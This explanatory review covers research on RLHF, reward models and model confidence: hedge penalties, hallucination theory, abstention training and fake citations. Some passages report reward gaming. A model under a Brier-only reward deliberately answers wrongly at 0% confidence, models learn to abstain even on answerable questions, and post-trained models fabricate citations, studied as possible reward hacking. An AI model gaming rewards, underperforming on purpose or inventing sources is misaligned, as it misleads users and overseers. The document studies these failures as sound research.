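Leng and colleagues ran the stronger test, but on stated confidence rather than wording. They started from versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B that had only had supervised fine-tuning, and trained copies with RLHF. In some runs, a quarter of the single-turn prompts also asked for a confidence score. They trained one copy on these prompts with the ordinary reward model and another with a corrected reward model, which they had tuned to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The table gives the ECE of Llama 3's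 stated confidence when it answered without written reasoning.

| Questions | Before RLHF | Ordinary reward, no confidence prompts | Ordinary reward, confidence prompts | Corrected reward, confidence prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 |
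| Professional subjects from MMLU | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 |
| GSM8K | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 |

The last two columns differ only in the reward model. The corrected reward gave a lower ECE on all six sets of questions, and did so for Mistral as well. Accuracy differed by about three points at most, so the improvement came mainly from lower stated confidence. This is good evidence that when a reward model favors high confidence, the model trained with it states higher confidence.

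The results in the second column complicate the popular belief. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but in Llama 3 it lowered ECE on four of the six sets, and on five of six when the model reasoned in writing first. In Mistral, ECE for direct answers changed by less than 0.02 on every set. Llama 3's calibration got clearly worse only when the training prompts asked for confidence scores and the ordinary reward model scored the replies. This is probably because the reward model's preference for high confidence scores has little effect when the answers contain no scores.

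Discrimination did not improve as consistently. With the corrected reward model, Mistral's AUROC for direct answers fell on five of the six sets. Llama 3's rose on five of six but never exceeded 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. The corrected reward mostly lowered the models' stated confidence and did much less to make that confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Leng and colleagues tried a second correction that leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the answer, scores what is left, and then computes

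reward = score + 2 × (score − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

with confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose an answer scores one point above the running average. Full confidence then earns an extra point, and zero confidence costs one. For an answer one point below the average, the bonus and the penalty swap places. This brought Llama 3's ECE on CommonsenseQA down to 0.046. On GSM8K it stayed at 0.80, because the model still claimed high confidence while getting only about one problem in ten right. Neither correction uses the true answers, so each can only match confidence to what the reward model likes, and a reward model that likes wrong answers will still teach misplaced confidence.

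### When authors assume the preference

Some work assumes that human raters prefer confident answers. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to agree with wrong answers suggested in the prompts. The reward also included a bonus for words and phrases such as "definitely", "certainly" and "no doubt". Sahoo says the bonus models an observed tendency for confident-sounding responses to get higher human ratings whether or not they are correct, and cites a paper on sycophancy for this claim.

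In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data for 23 features, including assertiveness. They then fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the raters' choices. But their conclusion is about agreement. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of a rater's choice, and truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen. They also found that people sometimes preferred a convincingly written response that confirmed a user's mistake to a correct one. This result cannot isolate a preference for confidence, because the two responses also differ in whether they agree with the user.

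Sahoo's experiment wrote a bonus for confident wording into the reward, so it can show how such a reward affects a model but not whether raters reward confidence. Even its evidence about the effect is weak. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.38). ECE was measured from the probabilities of lettered options, although the bonus targeted the model's wording. Seven of the eleven bonus terms, including "yes", "correct" and "exactly", also counted as signs of agreement in the main reward, so the experiment could not separate the effect of sounding confident from the effect of agreeing.

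In the essay *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that RLHF makes models indifferent to truth. The introduction states as fact that raters penalise responses that admit uncertainty. DeVilling later says that raters often pick a confident but slightly wrong response over a hedged but accurate one, and cites *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020).

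In that source's experiment, raters compared short summaries of Reddit posts and picked the better one. In a further analysis, they graded summaries for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Neither the task nor the main results on Reddit posts compared hedged summaries with confident ones. The experiment comes closest to supporting the claim that raters value completeness, since the models trained on feedback improved most in coverage and wrote longer summaries. But those models also improved in accuracy, which fits poorly with an essay about indifference to truth.

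Stiennon and colleagues released their comparisons, and Zhou and colleagues later coded four datasets for hedges, including OpenAI's summarisation feedback. DeVilling could have cited that analysis as evidence of a small bias against hedges, but it would not have supported the stronger claim that raters often choose a confident wrong answer over a hedged correct one.

### Verdict: it survives in a narrower form

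The claim that "RLHF rewards confidence" would be more accurate as "reward models penalise hedging". Tests that keep the answer fixed find this penalty in reward models built on several different base models, and it is mostly larger in recent ones. The claim that raters reward emphatic wording does not hold in the datasets that Zhou and colleagues coded. None of this work tests whether raters dislike hedges themselves or only the weaker answers that tend to contain them.

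The last link, from the reward model to the trained model, holds for stated confidence, since changing only the reward model changed the result in both Llama 3 and Mistral. It has not been tested for wording. A test would train two models with reward models that differ only in their penalty for hedges, then count the hedges each model writes.

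## Does scoring that gives nothing for "I don't know" teach guessing?

A reward model that penalises hedging could encourage confident guesses, but guessing may also have a source unrelated to human taste. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that ordinary right-or-wrong scoring is enough to encourage guessing, because a guess sometimes earns a point and "I don't know" never does. They argue that pretraining produces hallucinations (plausible falsehoods that models state as fact) even when every sentence in the training text is true, and that the usual scoring then discourages developers from removing them.

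### Why pretraining produces errors

The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out a birthday it has not seen.

To turn this into a theorem, Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with sorting them. They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Then they imagine a test in which half the items come from the training text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test if one counts a statement as "accepted" whenever the model's probability of writing it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem links the two tasks:

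err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement the base model writes is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test items the model sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model writes statements from the accepted group and how often the training text contains them.

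The proof covers two ways a model can fail the test. The first is accepting errors. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least that much to the model's error rate. The second is rejecting valid statements. If the rejected statements make up 10% of the training text, about 10% of a calibrated model's output must also be statements below the threshold. Valid statements account for little of that output, at most |V|/|E|, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so the rest must be errors.

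A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. If a model sorts 15% of the items wrongly and δ is 0.01, at least 28% of the statements it writes are errors.

Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the pretraining loss as one scales the probabilities of all accepted statements up or down together. Pretraining keeps δ small because a large δ would mean that this scaling could easily reduce the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues gave much the same reason for the calibration of base models.

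A further theorem sets a minimum error rate for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays: roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of observations seen only once to estimate how often the next one would be new. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, but a birthday that appears in only one obituary is a sign that many other people's birthdays do not appear at all, and a calibrated model will still state dates for some of those people.

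The guaranteed error rate is approximate because it leaves out several corrections. The largest, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, lowers the rate by about 12 percentage points at a million examples but only 1.5 points at a hundred million.

Hallucination is still not inevitable in a finished assistant, because models can abstain, as OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* points out. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood. It would have a large δ, since it would write "I don't know" far more often than people do in the training text. Post-training therefore has to disturb this kind of calibration to remove the errors, so a loss of calibration after post-training is not always damage. A model with a large δ could still give accurate percentages when a user asks how sure it is.

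### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Even a 1% chance makes guessing the better choice. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the guess earns

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8

and the model does better to abstain. With a penalty of L points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3. (The text of the 2025 paper pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

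Kalai and colleagues looked at how ten popular benchmarks score "I don't know". Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave it no credit, and the tenth, WildBench, gave it partial credit.

This argument is about scoring rules, and it holds whether a person or a program does the marking. Kalai and colleagues do not make the separate, popular claim that human raters reward confident guessing. They list RLHF among the methods that have reduced some hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

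The argument also relies on a step that the 2025 paper doesn't test experimentally. Benchmarks mostly measure finished models, so their scoring can affect a model only through developers, who use the scores to choose data, methods and versions. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an example from SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly every question and gets more than three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy is slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which makes many fewer errors because it often abstains. A developer who looked only at accuracy would prefer o4-mini.

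The journal version also reports a small experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Kalai and colleagues added the scoring rule to each SimpleQA question and set the penalty for an error to the equivalent of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

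The researchers then tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. On the ordinary test, it reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, and the lower accuracy would discourage a developer from adopting it. When the questions stated the penalty, it improved every model's score at every penalty. (With no penalty, where abstaining makes no sense, the model chose the better of its two answers instead.) This supports the claim that scoring affects which methods look good, but it does not show that developers have rejected such methods because of benchmark scores.

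### Using the score as a training reward

Reinforcement learning with checked answers applies right-or-wrong scoring directly to the model, which allows a stronger test. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both already trained as assistants, on factual questions from the NaturalQuestions dataset. In one run, a correct answer earned 1 point and everything else earned 0. In another, a correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer earned −1.

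| Model and reward | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama, right-or-wrong | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| Llama, errors cost a point | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Qwen, before training | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen, right-or-wrong | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen, errors cost a point | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |

Training with right-or-wrong scoring eliminated "I don't know" in both models, including on three question sets they had not trained on. Llama had rarely abstained before training, and it became correct more often, so it gave fewer wrong answers. Qwen had abstained on about a third of the questions, and after training its correct answers rose by 14 percentage points and its wrong answers by 18.5. On all four question sets, wrong answers fell for Llama and rose for Qwen.

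Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned both models to imitate the correct answers, without any reward. Abstention again fell to zero, and the models gave more wrong answers on NaturalQuestions than after reinforcement learning (60.0% for Llama and 69.9% for Qwen). This is probably because none of the examples said "I don't know". A model can therefore learn to guess by imitating examples that always give the correct answer, as well as from scoring.

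### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of rewarding abstention, a developer can require an answer every time and reward the model for stating its confidence accurately. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, compare many rewards of this kind. The best known comes from Mehul Damani and colleagues:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

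Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the squared term is the Brier score. If the model with a 30% chance of being right states 30% confidence, its average reward is 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09. If it states 90%, its average reward is 0.3 − 0.57 = −0.27. Under right-or-wrong scoring, its average reward would be 0.3 whatever confidence it stated.

The first term of the formula is essential. If the reward is the Brier penalty alone, the honest model gets −0.21, while a model that deliberately answers wrongly and states 0% confidence gets 0, the best possible score. When Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B with that reward, its stated confidence matched its results, but its accuracy dropped to almost zero on all four of their datasets, which made it useless. The same happened with a logarithmic penalty.

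Counting the Brier penalty twice causes a subtler failure. The best average reward for a model with probability p of being right is then p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative when p is below one half. The model therefore gets more reward by giving up on hard questions, though it still gets more by trying on easy ones. On a reading task with some of the source passages removed, accuracy fell from 21.0% under right-or-wrong scoring to 9.6% under the doubled penalty on the hardest questions, and from 62.7% to 53.0% on the easiest. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the model gave up altogether.

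In their main comparison, Tan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B with eight rewards that give a model no incentive to fail. These ranged from right-or-wrong scoring, through rewards that are lenient towards overconfidence and then Damani's reward, to rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence. Right-or-wrong scoring left the models the most overconfident, and overconfidence generally shrank as the rewards became stricter. The exception was Qwen3 4B on the difficult mathematics problems, where many of its answers were in an invalid format.

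Better calibration usually lowered accuracy only slightly. On the hardest questions in the BigMath dataset, Qwen2.5 got 32.3% right after right-or-wrong training and 31.2% with Damani's reward. But the strictest reward cut its accuracy on the easier problems in the difficult mathematics set from 53.1% to 33.1%, although in theory a model has no incentive to fail on those problems.

These runs differ only in the reward, so they are good evidence that the reward affects stated confidence, but they don't show that right-or-wrong scoring created the overconfidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the stated confidence of three released models before any further training. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 50%, and the models often stated as much confidence in wrong answers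 as in right ones. Right-or-wrong scoring doesn't reward such a model for changing its stated confidence.

Damani's reward had limited success when Wang and colleagues used it to train Qwen3 8B. Expected calibration error fell, but the model's confidence scores did not get better at separating right answers from wrong ones. From an easier mathematics benchmark to a harder one, the model's accuracy fell by 39.1%, while its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

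Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model already produces. Yaldiz and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why it left token probabilities overconfident. Training pushes the model towards each confidence value in proportion to how often the model states it, so if a model nearly always states 90% or 95%, training rarely pushes it towards 20%, even when 20% would get a higher reward. Wang and colleagues therefore add supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, using examples that cover the whole range of confidence. If a model solves a question in 20 of 50 attempts, its correct responses are given a confidence of 70% and its wrong ones 20%. Adding this stage improved both calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement learning methods.

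### When models abstain on everything

Rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" creates a different problem. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". A correct answer scored 1 point and a wrong one −1, and the researchers varied the reward for abstaining, r. Under this scoring, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2.

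| Reward for "I don't know" | Guessing pays above | Granite 2B abstains | Qwen3 4B abstains | Qwen3 4B wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 39.3% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7.0% | 6.5% | 33.3% |
| 0 | 50% | 78.0% | 16.0% | 27.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41.0% | 10.3% |

At a reward of −0.5 neither model abstained, which fits the theory, since picking one of four options at random is right 25% of the time. At higher rewards, Qwen abstained on some questions it had answered correctly and on many more it had answered wrongly, while Granite abstained on every question. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the small differences in the table mean little, but Granite's jump from 0% to 100% abstention is too large to be noise.

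If Granite could not tell which answers it knew, refusing everything was a sensible response to the reward. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show that models also abstain on questions they can answer. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions, penalizing errors and giving no reward or penalty for abstaining. They also tracked 500 other questions that the model usually got right. Its median probability of attempting an answer to these fell from nearly 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

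The hard questions caused the model to abstain on easy ones too. Suppose half the questions have a 95% chance of a correct answer and half a 20% chance, and a correct answer earns 1 point while an error costs 3. Answering an easy question earns 0.8 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 2.2. A model that answers everything loses 0.7 points per question, so training pushes it to answer less. Because the internal features that control abstention are partly shared across all questions, the model learns to abstain on easy questions as well as the hard ones it should skip. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions and left the rest of the training unchanged, the model kept answering the easy ones.

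Che and colleagues prove that the KL penalty, which holds a model near its starting point, becomes too weak to prevent this when the model rarely answers. If a is the model's probability of attempting an answer, the training signals from both the reward and the penalty contain the factor a(1 − a). That factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. A model that rarely answers therefore receives almost no signal to start answering again, even on questions where it would gain points. Meanwhile, its average reward climbs from below zero towards zero, which looks like progress on a training chart. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, also stopped answering within ten steps and recovered only after more than 6,000.

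Gao and colleagues describe another cause, which they call the "abstention trap". Their algorithm has the model write several responses to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Early on, many groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so "I don't know" scored highest. Groups that mixed correct answers with abstentions, where training would have favoured answering, were less common. Once the model abstains in every response to a question, all the scores are equal and it learns nothing more from that question.

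The same kind of algorithm can also change the penalty without anyone noticing, because it commonly divides scores by their spread within the group. Che and colleagues show that when attempts become rare, this division cancels the size of the penalty, so an error counts as much as a correct answer whatever penalty the developer chose. A penalty of 4.5 should make a model answer only when it is more than 82% confident, but in this situation training pushes it to answer whenever it is more than 50% confident.

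Training can also fail in the opposite direction. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite said "I don't know" 0.03% of the time before training. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it never did, because there were almost no abstentions to reinforce. When Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know", and then used reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39% of the problems.

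Researchers have found partial remedies. Gao and colleagues deducted a point for abstaining if any response in the group was correct and awarded a point for it if none was. They also used right-or-wrong scoring for part of the data at first, so that the model would keep attempting answers. Llama then answered 42.7% of NaturalQuestions correctly and 16.7% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. It gave more correct answers than it did with the simple penalty, but also somewhat more wrong ones.

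Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. Their model always answers and learns a confidence score, with a reward much like Damani's. The operator then withholds answers that score below a chosen level. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of answers that met the confidence level rose from 47% to about 80%. The researchers used a probe to read confidence from the model's internal activity, so they have not shown that the method works with confidence stated in words.

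### Fake citations

A made-up reference is an unusually clear case of guessing, because anyone can check whether the work exists. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) examines whether training rewards cause models to make up references. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training while doing worse at what the measure is meant to capture. Here the measure would be whether an answer looks well sourced. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before putting the questions to any model.

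The 900 questions cover US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third ask about well-known works, a third about real but obscure ones, and a third about works that do not exist. The twelve checkpoints tested come from three series of open models, Tülu 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and OLMo 2 at 13 billion. Each series includes the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and the final stage of training. Every checkpoint answered each question under four prompts. One was neutral, one asked for at least two citations, one said that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, and one asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources. The 43,200 answers contained 40,840 citations. Naboulsi checked these against databases, then used a language model with web search to check those that had no match.

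On the obscure works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fake citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after the final stage of post-training. Part of the reason is that base models rarely cite anything. The OLMo 2 base model gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers and the finished assistant in 76.3%, so the low starting figure is not evidence that base models cite more accurately.

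Most of the increase was already present after supervised fine-tuning, when the odds of a fake citation were 10 times those of the base models. The odds were 17 times those of the base models after DPO and also after the final stage. Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward, which suggests that much of the habit comes from imitating answers that contain references.

Naboulsi's clearest result compares prompts within the same models:

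| Checkpoints | Neutral prompt | Prompt asks for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The difference between the two changes is 47.8 points. Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, for a total of fifteen, and the difference fell to 41.5 points. The rise in post-trained models stayed almost the same, but the fall in base models largely disappeared because the newly added Qwen2.5 72B base model went from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations. Naboulsi does not know why this model behaves like a post-trained one.

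A prompt that asks for citations may also lead to longer answers, which have more room for fake ones. The prompt for a longer answer controls for this. The post-trained models gave fake citations in 45% of their answers to that prompt and 74% of their answers to the prompt that asked for citations, a gap of 28.4 points. The gap was 12.6 points under the checking procedure that Naboulsi had originally registered, which accepted some wrong database matches. Length alone does not explain the effect under either procedure. The number of citations explains a good part of it, since an answer with more references has more chances to include a fake one.

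Naboulsi's registered prediction about training failed. Naboulsi had expected fabrication to rise fastest on obscure works, because a real citation exists for them but the model probably hasn't memorised it. Instead, fabrication rose broadly. With twelve checkpoints, the odds of a fake citation rose 9% more per training stage for obscure works than for well-known ones, with a margin of error from −2% to 21%. This inconclusive result could have been due to a lack of data, since the design had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. With fifteen checkpoints, that chance was 83%, and the estimate changed sign, with the odds rising 7% less per stage for obscure works than for well-known ones.

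Naboulsi also built a simple scoring model that uses only surface features of citations, such as their number and format. It scored the final OLMo 2 model's answer higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% of pairs where both answers had the same number of citations. So a reward that counts references without checking them would give higher scores to the models that fabricate more, but nobody has shown that the rewards used for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 worked that way.

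The absolute rates are uncertain. Naboulsi labelled 150 citations by hand, and no second person checked the labels. The automatic procedure caught 78% of the fabricated citations, and 78% of those it flagged were fabricated. Errors of that size are too small to explain the differences between prompts.

Naboulsi's verdict on whether fake citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". The rival explanation is that post-training makes models better at following instructions, and a model that follows "give two citations" without being able to look anything up will invent them, whether or not a reward ever favoured invention. The length control cannot separate these explanations, because its prompt for a longer answer includes no instruction to give citations.

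Deciding between these explanations requires changing the reward during training. A researcher could train two copies of one fine-tuned checkpoint on the same prompts, rewarding one copy for every citation and the other only for citations to existing works. Both copies would get the same practice in following instructions, so if the first fabricated more citations than it had at the start and the second did not, the reward would be the cause.

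### Verdict: it survives as a claim about training rewards

Gao and colleagues varied only the reward and found the same result in two model families. When "I don't know" earned no more than a wrong answer, the models stopped saying it. The models were small and the questions short, so the size of the effect in the largest commercial systems is unknown. Although the models stopped abstaining, wrong answers increased only in the one that had often abstained before.

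Kalai and colleagues make the broader claim that benchmark scoring makes hallucinations persist by influencing what developers choose. That claim is not tested, and neither is the claim that rewards cause fake citations.

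## Does a model sound surer when it knows less?

If training makes models guess, users need to know whether guesses sound less certain than other answers. According to a popular belief, models sound most certain when they know least. The Axios article *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* makes the milder claim that wrong answers come in "polished, hyper-confident language", but it reports no measurements of wording.

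People who hold this belief often run three claims together:

- Models are overconfident on average.
- The wording of an answer carries no information about whether the answer is right.
- The wording is more certain when the answer is wrong.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gives a percentage with each answer and sometimes adds "definitely". The numbers here are invented.

| | Answers | Average stated confidence | Answers with "definitely" |
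|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 90% | 15 (25%) |
| Wrong | 40 | 90% | 10 (25%) |

This model is overconfident by 30 points, but it does not sound surer when it is wrong. It uses "definitely" at the same rate in right and wrong answers. If it used the word more often in wrong answers, readers could treat it as a warning.

### The 34% figure

The most specific version of the belief is that models are 34% more likely to use phrases such as "definitely", "certainly" and "without question" when their information is incorrect. Yaseen makes this claim in *Your AI Sounds Most Confident Right Before It's Wrong*, an article on the developer site DEV Community. People often credit the figure to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), but Yaseen cites no source and does not say which models or questions it comes from. No original study has turned up, at MIT or anywhere else.

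The credit to MIT may be a mix-up. Later in the article, Yaseen recommends Thermometer, an MIT method for calibrating a model's confidence. MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* describes another MIT method, a measure of uncertainty that flags models that are confident but wrong. Neither method involves counting confident words in right and wrong answers.

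Yaseen also writes that an invented court ruling "sounds identical in delivery" to the statement that Paris is the capital of France. This means that wording carries no information about whether a statement is true, which contradicts the 34% figure.

Even if the figure were correct, it wouldn't help a reader much. In the invented example, "definitely" would appear in about 13 of the 40 wrong answers instead of 10. Answers with the word would then be right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for answers without it.

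### Overconfidence grows with difficulty

The evidence that models are overconfident on average is much stronger. Trent Cash and Daniel Oppenheimer of Carnegie Mellon University found that chatbots including ChatGPT and Gemini regularly overestimated how well they had answered, according to Axios' *AI is overconfident even when wrong, says report* (2025). In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions and asked for a probability with each answer. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

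Difficulty had a large effect that the average doesn't show. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, where they got 58.6% right. All but the smallest model were underconfident on science questions and SAT reading questions, which were easy for them.

These sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built one, LifeEval, that let them vary difficulty alone. The prompt gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model predicts the age at death and states how likely the prediction is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the actual chance from US life tables.

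| Margin allowed | Average stated confidence | Actual chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

As the task got harder, the models' confidence fell by 46 points, too little to match the 82-point fall in their accuracy. This may be one source of the popular belief, since the gap between confidence and accuracy is widest where the task is hardest. But confidence can still be low where the gap is wide, and at a margin of one year the models rated their answers as probably wrong.

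Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation, according to Michael and colleagues, is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. A model that can't judge difficulty well will state roughly its usual confidence on every question, which is too high for hard questions and too low for easy ones, even if the model isn't overconfident in general.

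Models differ greatly in how well they judge difficulty. On LifeEval, Claude Haiku 3 stated 79.8% confidence on average, but its actual chance of being right was 53.0%. Its overconfidence grew by about 10 points for every 10-point drop in the best achievable chance, so its confidence barely responded to difficulty. DeepSeek-R1's overconfidence grew by only about half a point for the same drop. The correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right averaged 0.94 in the five models sold as reasoning models and 0.48 in the six chat models.

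These findings all concern numbers that the researchers asked for, and users rarely ask for them. Michael and colleagues dropped 54 responses in which a model answered with words such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had no rule for scoring them.

### A task that reversed the signal

In one recent experiment, several models stated higher confidence when they were wrong. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short handwritten exam answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The models had to match them to a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man, and state their confidence in each match. The table gives accuracy and confidence when the models saw no information about the texts' origin. The correlations also cover three variants of the prompt.

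| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Correlation of confidence with being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

Random matching would give 33% accuracy. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o were more confident when wrong, while the correlations between confidence and accuracy for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek are indistinguishable from zero. DeepSeek's confidence hardly varied, so it could not have tracked accuracy. Lee concludes that a confidence score is better evidence of which model produced it than of whether the answer is right.

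That conclusion holds for this task, but the task was unusual because Lee deliberately chose texts whose style suggests the wrong age. The 17-year-old wrote the most formal and hedged answer, and the 45-year-old wrote a casual one about ice hockey tickets. A model that relies on the rule "formal means older" will be sure and wrong on these texts. On ordinary texts, where the rule is more often right, relying on it could make confidence and accuracy rise together.

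Using only three texts also creates a statistical problem. Suppose a model is always 90% sure about two texts that it mixes up, and 80% sure about a third that it gets right. Its confidence is then perfectly negatively correlated with being right, but more sessions with the same three texts would not show whether this holds for a fourth. Lee ran 1,081 sessions and presents the work as a case study, not as an estimate of how often models behave this way.

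### Hedges and emphasis in ordinary answers

The popular belief is about wording, and *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of it. The researchers put 142 factual questions to five open models from Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and Nvidia, without asking the models how sure they were. Raters sorted the answers into three groups. Hedged answers contained phrases such as "I think" or "might", assertive ones contained words such as "definitely", and most plain statements fell in between.

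The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, which is the opposite of what the belief predicts. But hedging was only a weak sign of error. Errors made up 64.0% of the hedged answers and 40.2% of the unhedged ones, and the wording distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

To test directly what happens when a model knows less, Sadi and colleagues also asked each question again with a crucial detail removed. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of these incomplete questions. When they did answer, their error rate was 52.0%, compared with 39.1% on the complete questions.

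| | Complete question | Incomplete question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with a hedge | 8.2% | 16.4% |
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 22.3% | 27.3% |

The models sounded somewhat less sure when a question was missing a detail. Figures from Sadi and colleagues imply that hedging rose from about 14% to 22% of all answers, right and wrong, and the models did not answer a third of the incomplete questions at all. But Sadi and colleagues emphasise that wrong answers to incomplete questions were not hedged significantly more often than wrong answers to complete ones. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned the missing detail. If a question asks about "this chief" without saying which one, and the model answers with a tribe's name, the user usually gets no warning that the model picked a chief.

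Words like "definitely" were too rare to test the 34% figure. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers, about 11 of 518, were assertive. The AUROC implies that at most about ten of the 651 right answers were. With counts this small, a difference of 34% in either direction could easily be chance.

Coding the hedges also involved some judgment. The two raters at first agreed only moderately about wording, with a kappa of 0.50 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They reread the definitions, scored the wording again and then agreed perfectly. The models were also told to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedging.

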